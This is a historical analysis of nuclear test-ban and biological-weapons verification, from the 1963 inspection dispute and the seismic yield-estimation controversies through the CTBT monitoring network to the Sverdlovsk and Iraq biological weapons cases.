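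The Soviet offer of December 1962 followed a misunderstanding that the two governments never cleared up. That autumn Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had spoken informally with Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Khrushchev believed Dean had offered two to four inspections a year, and he wrote to Kennedy on 19 December that he would accept two or three. Kennedy (1963), in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, answered that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. This was already a large reduction, and Kennedy had hoped the Soviets would make a matching concession. Khrushchev replied in January that he thought inspection generally unnecessary and had agreed to two or three visits a year only to get a treaty.

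No American record of the conversation exists. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean said he had suggested eight to ten inspections, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes, which might explain how the number two entered the Soviet account. Dean also said no interpreter was present, but Burr and Montford name one, Alexander Akalovsky, who supported Dean's version. Whatever Dean said, the consequences were serious. Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his political credit with his colleagues to get them to accept three inspections.

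Some participants expected the two sides to compromise on five inspections, between the three and seven they had proposed. But the sides also disagreed about unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes". The Soviet Union offered three, and the United States wanted eight to ten. Kennedy objected that the three proposed sites were outside the most active earthquake zones. Stations there would help to detect more events but do little to show which ones were earthquakes. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the sites. The negotiators had also not agreed how inspectors would travel or how much ground they could search, and the National Academies doubt that anyone can know whether they would have reached agreement.

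In the same letter, Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions against spying by inspectors on their way to a site, and admitted that he did not fully understand why inspections were so difficult for Khrushchev. Khrushchev told the British ambassador in March 1963 that the West wanted inspections so that it could "introduce spies into the USSR". He had some basis for this suspicion. Eisenhower had privately valued the test ban as a way to get "qualified observers" into the country, and Soviet security had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had given the West important information about Soviet forces. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Britain had refused inspections in the 1930s for the same reason. Both states were hiding a general military weakness, which had little to do with whether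 they would cheat.

### What the treaty prohibits

In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed two treaties, a complete ban with inspections and a limited ban without them. The Soviet Union rejected both. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a limited ban but withdrew his offer of inspections. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled a text ten days later.

The text, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964), has only five articles. Article I bans any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. The wider phrase covers peaceful explosions, such as blasting a canal, because an observer could not easily tell them from weapons tests. The article also bans an explosion anywhere else if it spreads radioactive debris outside the territory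 of the state that conducts it.

*The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect* (Bechhoefer, 1973) explains that without the debris rule, a state could have buried a bomb three feet down, covered it with loose dirt and called the test underground. The rule is easier on large countries, because debris that leaks from a test in the middle of Siberia may never reach a border, while the same leak in Panama almost certainly would.

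Article I also forbids parties from encouraging or taking part in anyone else's prohibited tests. The remaining articles deal with amendments, joining, withdrawal and the official languages. None provides for inspections, an exchange of data or a body to hear complaints. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, had insisted on a right to withdraw.

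### Fallout and testing after 1963

None of the states that joined the treaty tested in the atmosphere during its first ten years. Delcoigne's *The Test Ban Treaty*, in a collection that the IAEA published for the tenth anniversary, reports that 5 per cent as much strontium-90, a long-lived component of fallout, reached the ground in 1970 as in 1963. An American official writing in the same collection more cautiously estimated a roughly tenfold fall. Continued testing would have pushed the levels above those of 1963.

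In an article printed with Delcoigne's, Frank Barnaby, then director of SIPRI, counted all announced and presumed tests up to July 1973:

| States | In the air, July 1945–August 1963 | In the air, August 1963–July 1973 | Underground or under water, July 1945–August 1963 | Underground or under water, August 1963–July 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 193 | 0 | 111 | 261 |
| Soviet Union | 161 | 0 | 3 | 121 |
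| Britain | 21 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France and China | 4 | 43 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 379 | 43 | 120 | 394 |

Testing overall did not slow down after the treaty. Countries carried out an average of about 28 tests a year before it and about 44 a year in the decade after, though the earlier average includes the slow start of the 1940s and the pause from late 1958. The United States began a new series of underground tests in Nevada within a week of signing. Barnaby concluded that the treaty had not visibly slowed the arms race, except perhaps in very large bombs, whose military value he doubted.

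France and China refused to sign, and Barnaby thought them unlikely ever to join a treaty that gave the three original parties a privileged position. Kennedy had hoped the ban would pressure China to stop its weapons programme, but China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and went on testing in the air until 1980. France held 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific before moving its tests underground in the mid-1970s. Kennedy had hinted to President de Gaulle that American help might make such tests unnecessary, but de Gaulle turned him down. When the United States later blocked exports of components for the French test programme, Bechhoefer reports, France apparently bought the important ones from Sweden.

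Nobody found that any party had secretly tested in the air, under water or in space. Barnaby argued that the ban largely enforced itself, because hiding such a test would be difficult and expensive, and a nuclear power that wanted one badly enough would probably withdraw from the treaty first. It could also keep developing weapons through underground tests.

The debris rule was harder to apply. In January 1965 a Soviet underground test leaked, and Japan's weather bureau reportedly measured more radioactivity from it than from China's bomb test the previous October. When the United States asked for an explanation, the Soviet ambassador answered that the quantity was too small to count as a violation. The head of the American disarmament agency told senators that the leak might be a "technical" violation. In October 1966 another Soviet test apparently leaked within 15 minutes of a Chinese explosion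 in the air, so analysts may not have been able to tell the debris of the two apart. American tests leaked too, although the United States reported no debris outside its borders. Bechhoefer concludes that the two governments agreed to overlook such cases. The treaty does not specify how much debris is too much, and no international body existed to decide.

Reducing fallout also made a complete ban less likely. The National Academies find that public pressure faded once the superpowers stopped testing in the air, and that the two governments made little serious effort to negotiate a complete ban for the next 14 years.

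### How much did verification decide?

Fear of fallout alone would have produced almost the same treaty. Airborne debris was the main danger to the public and also some of the best evidence of a test, so banning the explosions that outsiders could detect meant banning nearly all those that contaminated other countries. The match between the treaty and the available sensors is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that verification determined the treaty's scope. But fallout cannot explain why the three governments argued about underground tests for so long, since a well-contained underground test produces hardly any. They argued because a complete ban might also have slowed the arms race and the spread of nuclear weapons, and they genuinely disagreed about inspections.

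The treaty's limits differ from what the parties could check in two ways. The treaty bans tests in space at any distance, whereas the 1960 American draft had banned them only out to distances at which detection was feasible, and the United States had not yet launched the satellites that were to monitor the ban. Hidden tests in deep space were probably too difficult and expensive to worry about. The treaty also allows underground explosions of any size, although large ones were much easier to detect than small ones. Brown had suggested in 1959 that a treaty might forbid those above 100 or 150 kilotons, and a treaty based only on detection would have included some limit of that kind.

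Military interests help to explain why the treaty did not limit large underground tests. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs told Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, that American superiority required "an energetic test program in all environments". They accepted the limited treaty that August on four conditions: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-supported weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the air, and better monitoring of other countries. McNamara had already told Kennedy that a ban confined to the atmosphere would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. A limit on large underground tests would also have raised new arguments about measurement, and in July 1963 both governments wanted a quick agreement.

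Kennedy's officials believed that the Senate would reject any test ban the Chiefs openly opposed. In June 1963 they avoided publishing their latest draft of a complete ban because they feared what the Chiefs might tell Congress about it. A deal with Khrushchev on five inspections might therefore have failed in the Senate. With the Chiefs' support, the treaty that was signed passed by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than the required two-thirds.

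The history of the seismic data also suggests that the technical evidence did not decide the outcome. Opponents of a ban used the pessimistic findings of 1959 as proof that it could not be verified, but the correction in 1962 did not win them over or bring the two governments together. This fits Gallagher's view that political coalitions decide how much verification is enough. Verification seems to have mattered most in making the limited treaty easy to accept, because neither government had to admit inspectors or trust the other's word. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders a reason to want an agreement soon, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another. A complete ban would have required the two governments to agree on inspections and their military establishments to give up testing.

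## From a partial ban to a worldwide sensor network: moving the line as seismology improved

Seismologists became much better at telling underground tests from earthquakes in the three decades after the 1963 test ban, but treaty limits tightened more slowly. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. That limit was never lowered before 1996, when the United States and Russia signed a treaty banning tests of every size.

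Much of the early progress came from Project Vela. According to the National Academies, the American government started it after the pessimistic findings of 1959. One branch paid for more than a hundred standard seismometers around the world, and another began launching satellites in October 1963 to watch for explosions in space. None of this needed Soviet consent. Vela also exploded nuclear devices underground to study their signals, including LONGSHOT in Alaska in 1965.

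### Reading a yield from a seismogram

The fastest waves from an explosion, called P waves, pass through the Earth and reach stations thousands of kilometres away. Analysts measure the largest swing in the first few seconds of the recording, divide it by the duration of one cycle, take the logarithm and add a correction for distance. The average over many stations is the magnitude, m. They then convert it into a yield with a formula fitted to earlier explosions whose yields they know:

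m = a + b·log Y

- Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10.
- a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion at that site.
- b is the increase in magnitude when the yield grows tenfold.

Solving for the yield gives Y = 10^((m − a)/b). The constants a and b depend on the rock. The American government's values were classified, but *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives published values for hard rock: a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for the Nevada test site, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan.

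The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, explains the difference. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits seismic waves strongly. An analyst who uses the Nevada formula for a Soviet test will therefore overestimate its yield.

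| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test in Nevada: 3.92 + 0.81 × log 150 | 5.683 |
| Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk: 4.45 + 0.75 × log 150 | 6.082 |
| Yield of the Semipalatinsk test according to the Nevada formula: 10^((6.082 − 3.92)/0.81) | About 470 kilotons |

A gap of only 0.4 in magnitude makes a test look three times its actual size. On these figures, any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would have appeared to break a 150-kiloton limit. The Nevada formula had already produced an error of this size for LONGSHOT, giving a yield of 300 kilotons when the actual yield was 80.

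### The 150-kiloton limit

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. A treaty on long-range missiles was not ready, and Nixon, a month away from resigning over Watergate, wanted an agreement to show for the summit. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a Russian account, says that negotiators wrote the text in about three weeks and printed it with a blank space for the yield limit.

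The head of the American disarmament agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. In Moscow Nixon proposed 100, but Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, raised the figure to 150 overnight because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, write that stations outside the testing country could easily have monitored any of the three limits. They think the Americans chose 150 because it would interfere least with the American weapons programme. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since very large tests in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could test on a remote Arctic island.

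The limit did not take effect until 1976, and the United States used the delay to test warheads for its next generation of missiles. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to peaceful explosions, which could otherwise have served as cover for weapons tests. It allowed observers from the other side to measure each explosion on site when a group of blasts had a combined yield above 150 kilotons.

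The negotiators knew about the geology problem. Under the 1974 treaty, each side would describe the rock at its test sites and give the yields of some past or new tests, so that the other could calibrate its formula. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* describes this as a significant degree of cooperation. But the two sides would exchange the data only when they ratified the treaty. Ratification was delayed because President Ford did not want a Senate debate during his election campaign, and President Carter preferred to seek a complete ban.

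### How legal tests came to look like violations

From April 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers unanimously accepted that its estimates needed a correction for geology. To avoid underestimating Soviet tests, however, they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. In the example above, half the correction would reduce the estimate from 470 kilotons to about 265, still far over the limit.

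Critics of the treaty thought the correction was political. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* says that the Carter White House ordered a new method that in effect lowered the estimates. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union had "likely" violated the limit, and his administration repeated the charge for the rest of his presidency.

*Nuclear Test Detection*, from the University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute, reports that some accusers put individual tests at 260 to 800 kilotons. But when the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes allowed for the geology, they found that the seven largest Soviet tests of 1976–1982 were all close to 150 kilotons. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) also attributed the accusations to a failure to account for the difference between the US and Soviet test sites.

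Even with the right correction, estimates vary by chance. Officials assumed an uncertainty factor of two, so 95 per cent of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a country could not rely on this error to cheat, because a 300-kiloton test would have only about one chance in 40 of appearing legal. A series of such tests would almost certainly reveal the violation.

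Their reply works for random error, which changes from test to test. But an error in the geological correction shifts every estimate from a site in the same direction, so further tests will not expose it. Calibrating the site with explosions of known yield can correct it. The Senate hesitated to approve the treaty because it doubted the measurements. Without ratification, the calibration data that could have improved them did not arrive until June 1988.

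The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. The office concluded that both records were what would be expected if the two countries were testing up to the limit and complying with it. Van der Vink directed that study, so it does not independently confirm his later article. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was trying to show that a test ban could be monitored. In 1987 the Livermore weapons laboratory also told the Senate that Soviet testing was consistent with the limit. Its statement is more persuasive because the weapons laboratories opposed a complete ban.

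### Measuring each other's bombs

Reagan wanted to measure yields on site by a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the rate at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic methods could do about as well at a calibrated site. CORRTEX also requires advance notice and permission to enter the test site, so it cannot detect secret tests.

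In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try their methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment. Each would explode one bomb at its own test site, and scientists from both countries would measure both yields on site (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Joint Verification Experiment*). The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988 and the one at Semipalatinsk in September. According to a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), the United States aimed to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX.

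The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. According to the Soviet news agency TASS, distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the yield the Americans had planned. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty, and it probably did, since an uncertainty factor of 1.3 easily covers the excess. But the administration had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt when seismic estimates put them slightly over the limit.

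The experiment showed that each side could work at the other's test site. Negotiators then wrote on-site measurement into new verification protocols. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling the Soviet violations "likely" and said only that past evidence had suggested them. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously that September.

Van der Vink and Paine charged that opponents of a complete ban had used the measurement dispute to delay one. Some of the best evidence for this came from Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who himself opposed a complete ban. He wrote in 1988 that people in the government regarded the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues, because time spent on it would help to hold off a complete ban. His account helps to explain why better seismology did not end the argument, though it does not prove that every official who doubted the measurements was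 insincere.

### Building a network before there was a treaty

Meanwhile, scientists were preparing to monitor a ban that their governments had not agreed to. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries, and their task was only to design a system for sharing seismic data. They worked out how national stations would send recordings to international centres in a common format, and tested the system in worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991 and in a third that began in 1995. When governments were ready to negotiate a complete ban, much of the technical design already existed.

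Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had also made progress on inspections in their talks of 1977–1980. They dropped the annual quota of inspections, on which Kennedy and Khrushchev had failed to agree. Instead, any party could request an inspection, and the party asked could accept or explain why it was unnecessary. American officials had concluded that a state that had carried out a secret test would never let inspectors reach the site, whatever the treaty said, so the other parties would have to weigh its refusal as evidence. The Soviet Union also agreed to accept ten unmanned seismic stations. The talks lapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Reagan's election.

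Private scientists were the first to put American seismometers near the Soviet test site. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council installed three temporary stations around it under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. One station clearly recorded a ten-tonne chemical explosion 255 km away. The following year members of Congress proposed a government network of 12 stations. The White House rejected the proposal, while a Pentagon official complained to the Senate that seismologists had no hard data on Soviet tests.

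Distant stations had improved too. Ringdal (1990) calculated that a sensor array in Norway, 3,800 km from Semipalatinsk, should detect tests there as small as 0.1 kilotons. Identifying such a small event as a nuclear test is harder than detecting it, but the Office of Technology Assessment was confident that outside stations could monitor a 10-kiloton limit. It suggested starting with that limit, building a network that could monitor one or two kilotons, and lowering the limit with experience. The two governments kept the limit at 150 kilotons, even though the limitations of monitoring technology no longer justified one that high.

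### The 1996 ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, prohibits every nuclear explosion. In a statement published by the CTBTO (2019), which runs the treaty's monitoring system, a group of senior advisers stressed that the ban covers explosions of any yield. The complete monitoring system would have 321 stations and 16 laboratories.

| Sensor | Planned stations | What it detects |
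|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves through the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |

Fifty of the seismic stations send data continuously, and the other 120 supply it on request. According to the CTBTO (2026), 307 of the 337 facilities were certified and operating in February 2026, and the system could identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. The treaty therefore bans tests that its sensors may miss. Its supporters had long argued that such small tests would add little to an experienced nuclear power's capabilities. This argument applies the American standard of effective verification to a complete ban.

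*Article IV*, an American government analysis of the treaty's verification rules, points out that the rules set no numerical detection threshold. The organisation's staff collect and analyse data for all members but may not say whether a state has complied. Members decide that themselves, and may also use their own satellites and sensors.

If the treaty were in force, any member could request an on-site inspection based on the network's data, its own intelligence, or both. An executive council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members would have to approve the request. Inspectors would arrive within six days of the request. Up to 40 of them could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 km across, for 60 days or, with an extension, 130. The inspected state could protect unrelated secrets through managed access, which lets it cover equipment or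 restrict entry as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that it has complied.

These inspections have never been available, because the treaty takes effect only when all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear technology have ratified it. Each of the 44 therefore has a veto, including those with the strongest reasons to keep testing. Nine ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, after a debate about verification and about whether old warheads would remain reliable without tests.

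### North Korea's tests

The network operates even though the treaty is not in force, and its seismic stations detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. The first test probably had a yield below one kiloton. *Seismic detection of strong ground motions by MW5.6 North Korean nuclear explosion* gives magnitudes of 5.0 for the September 2016 test and 5.6 for the last one, a year later. In both tests, more than half of the seismic energy came from a uniform outward push, which is typical of an explosion.

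Seismic waves can show that an explosion took place, but only radioactive material proves that it was nuclear. About two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, a station in northern Canada detected traces of xenon, a gas that can seep out through cracks in the rock. Xenon readings were less useful for measuring yields. *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions* compared later readings taken in Russia with a model of how the gas escapes, and found them consistent with any yield from one to ten kilotons.

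North Korea was also an easy case in some ways. It announced its tests and carried them out at a site that analysts were already watching, so its record is weaker evidence of how the network would perform against a state trying to hide its tests.

### Hiding a test in a cavity

The most effective way to hide a test is probably decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large cavity to muffle it. The Office of Technology Assessment estimates that this weakens low-frequency waves by a factor of about 70 but high-frequency waves by only 7 to 10, which is one reason to place stations close enough to record the high-frequency waves. At Semipalatinsk, a five-kiloton test would normally have a magnitude of about 5.0. A 70-fold reduction would lower that by about 1.8 (log 70), to about 3.1.

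Mining explosions can produce signals of that size. In the early 1990s some experts feared there would be several every hour, far too many to investigate. Khalturin and colleagues found the real number was about a hundred times smaller. Miners usually fire many charges a fraction of a second apart, which breaks rock efficiently but produces weak seismic waves.

The tester also has to dig the cavity in secret. Sykes calculated that hiding an eight-kiloton explosion would take a cavern the size of the largest Egyptian pyramid, and satellites should be able to spot the excavation. The Office of Technology Assessment considered decoupling impractical above ten kilotons. It thought a determined state could decouple explosions of up to ten kilotons in salt, which is easier to hollow out, and explosions below one or two kilotons in other kinds of rock as well. The state could not be sure in advance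 that the muffling would work.

### The allegation about June 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that an American official gave the time as 09:18 GMT and the magnitude as about 2.75. China denied the charge. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) notes that China's last acknowledged test was in 1996.

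JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) compares two statements by Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO. On 6 February he said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day in question. On 17 February he added that it had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time the Americans had given for the alleged test. The statements are compatible because the events were far below the 500-tonne level and the CTBTO said it could not confidently determine their cause from this data alone. The seismologist Ben Dando told NPR much the same in a report carried by Connecticut Public (2026).

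The magnitude alone cannot establish the size or cause of the event. If the Semipalatinsk formula held for such a small event in western China, a magnitude of 2.75 would correspond to roughly five tonnes of explosive packed tightly in hard rock. A fully decoupled explosion of about 1.5 kilotons could produce the same signal, as could an earthquake or a mining blast. The recordings confirm that there was a seismic event at the time the United States gave. They also make a well-coupled test of 500 tonnes or more very unlikely, but they cannot show whether China tested a weapon. The United States may have unpublished intelligence that outsiders cannot assess. Both governments also had political reasons for their positions. President Trump had announced in 2025 that the United States would resume testing, and China called the accusation a pretext for doing so.

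An inspection might have helped in the summer of 2020, if the treaty had been in force and 30 council members had agreed to it. But the network's estimated locations for the two events are almost 60 km apart, so a single inspection area could not have included both. By 2026 the short-lived radioactive gases that inspectors look for would have decayed, and inspectors would probably have had to drill for evidence.

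## The 1972 ban on biological weapons: a prohibition without inspections

The negotiators of the test bans spent decades trying to match what they prohibited to what they could detect. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972, bans all weapons that cause disease with living organisms or the toxins they make, but has no inspectors. Almost every country has joined it. The Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, began secretly expanding its biological weapons programme within about two years of signing.

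### Why biology is hard to inspect

A vaccine factory may grow a disease-causing bacterium in a fermenter, a tank of warm nutrient broth, and a weapons factory can use the same tank and the same bacterium. Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* contrasts biological weapons with chemical ones. Sarin and mustard gas have no legitimate uses, and an army needs many tonnes of them, whereas small amounts of a biological agent can matter militarily and most of the dangerous agents also have peaceful uses. Doctors, for example, treat patients with botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known.

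A state that can make a biological weapon quickly does not have to keep a stockpile for an inspector to find. A bacterial culture that doubles every 30 minutes grows about a millionfold in ten hours, which would turn a gram into a tonne overnight. Real cultures slow down as they use up their nutrients, but Tucker estimates that modern continuous fermenters could still produce a militarily significant quantity in days. Advanced drug factories also have built-in systems that clean the tanks and pipes with hot water and microbe-killing chemicals. These could remove all traces of an agent in a few hours, so even inspectors who came at short notice might find nothing. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this is the worst combination, because the state can get the weapon quickly and its rival has little chance of noticing the attempt.

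Defensive research also makes the ban harder to verify, because scientists who test a vaccine or a gas mask need the agent it is meant to stop, and may need to spray it into the air. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet to see how well it worked, and that a Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts to see whether anyone would notice. The factory made only harmless bacteria, and American officials called both projects defensive, probably sincerely. But a foreign inspector would have found a secret factory and part of a bomb, and a government with an illegal programme would have given the same explanation.

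Paxton (2026) writes in *Trump-Xi Summit* that using a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. Biology therefore scores badly on both of Vaynman and Volpe's dimensions, distinguishability and integration.

### How the treaty came to have no checks

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. Many also reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In the 1960s, disarmament talks treated the two together. In August 1968, Britain proposed separating them, because armies valued chemical weapons and would not give them up without strict verification.

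Britain presented a draft treaty in July 1969. Fred Mulley, the British disarmament minister, acknowledged that verification in the usual sense was impossible, since a secret plant might be no bigger than a small house or a large garage. The draft instead provided for investigations after a suspected violation. A state that believed it had been attacked with biological weapons could ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, and other complaints would go to the Security Council.

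That November, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. He ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, limited research to defence, and endorsed the aims of the British draft. A few months later he extended the decision to toxins. His advisers thought the weapons unpredictable and too slow to affect a battle, and the United States could deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from an American programme how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

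They judged that a nuclear power had little military need for the weapons, not that the weapons would fail. American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs released upwind could reach people over very large areas.

The Soviet Union insisted on banning biological and chemical weapons together until March 1971, when it abruptly accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons. In August the two superpowers submitted matching drafts, which left out the Secretary-General's investigations. SIPRI observed that in early arms control the superpowers agreed only on what was easy to check or seemed not to need checking, and this treaty fits that pattern well. American officials accepted the risk of missing a violation because they did not expect one to change the military balance.

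### What the treaty bans

Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. The article defines forbidden agents by purpose instead of listing organisms, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, cites as the rule's great advantage that it automatically covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet.

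The disadvantage is that an inspector could not tell whether a laboratory was violating the treaty just by identifying what it held. A kilogram of anthrax spores might be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another, depending on why its owner had it, and the treaty sets no numerical limits. A ban that depends on purpose is therefore much harder to check than a limit on missiles or a ban on nuclear explosions.

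Two articles deal with suspected violations. Article V requires the parties to consult each other and cooperate in solving problems. Cuba used it in 1997 to accuse the United States of releasing crop-eating insects from an aircraft, and Russia used it in 2022 to accuse the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. Both consultations ended without agreement. Under Article VI, a party can complain to the Security Council, which can open an investigation unless one of its five permanent members vetoes it. Russia is the only state to have filed such a complaint. In November 2022 only China joined it in voting for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

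### Sverdlovsk and the Soviet programme

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, killed at least 66 people. In March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference, the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. This was plausible, because anthrax occurs naturally in the region's livestock and people can catch it by eating infected meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat theory to scientists in the United States, and several prominent Americans found it credible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier urged the US government to give up biological weapons.

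The evidence against the Soviet account came mostly from people in the city. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB. These showed damage to the chest lymph nodes typical of people who have inhaled the spores. In 1992 and 1993 Meselson led a team that asked survivors and families where each victim had been in early April 1979. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from a military biological facility. Sheep and cattle had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April.

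The study settled how the victims caught anthrax, but the outbreak alone could not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Less than a gram of spores might have caused it, and a defensive laboratory could conceivably have released that much. Defectors supplied the evidence of a weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, reached Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a senior manager, went to the United States in 1992.

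They described a network of ostensibly civilian institutes and factories called Biopreparat, which the Soviet government had set up in 1973–74 alongside its military laboratories. Alibek said the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, was designed to produce 300 tonnes of anthrax in about seven months if war threatened. Much of the Soviet capability consisted of factories on standby, which were easier to pass off as civilian than stored weapons. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in violation of the treaty.

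Alibek also said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating. The United States had destroyed its stockpile, but without inspections it had no good way to prove that it had stopped making biological weapons. The lack of inspections helped the Soviet Union hide its violations and gave its scientists an excuse for them.

### Iraq's missing growth medium

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, as a condition of the Gulf War ceasefire, so the treaty did not fully bind it in the 1980s. After the war, UN inspectors in Iraq had powers that no state would normally accept. For four years Iraq told them that it had done only a little defensive research, and that its large plant at Al Hakam made animal feed and pesticides.

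The inspectors made progress by tracing Iraq's purchases. They learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, and they could not account for about 17 tonnes. Iraq said the medium was for hospital tests, but its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the missing amount alone would have lasted them at least 85 years. The medium had also come in large drums, whereas hospitals buy small packages because it soon spoils once opened. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin. The following month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with them.

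Iraq shows that inspectors can uncover a biological weapons programme if they have enough access and records to follow. But the inspectors there worked in a defeated country under a Security Council mandate, and Iraq still resisted them for four years. A country with its own supply of growth medium would also have left fewer records.

### Visits to Russia, Britain and the United States

Pasechnik's information led Britain and the United States to press Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw test chambers and production capacity that were hard to explain as vaccine work, but their hosts denied any wrongdoing. A Soviet team that included Alibek toured American sites in December. He later said the visit had convinced him the American programme had ended, but his superiors still wanted a report alleging that it continued.

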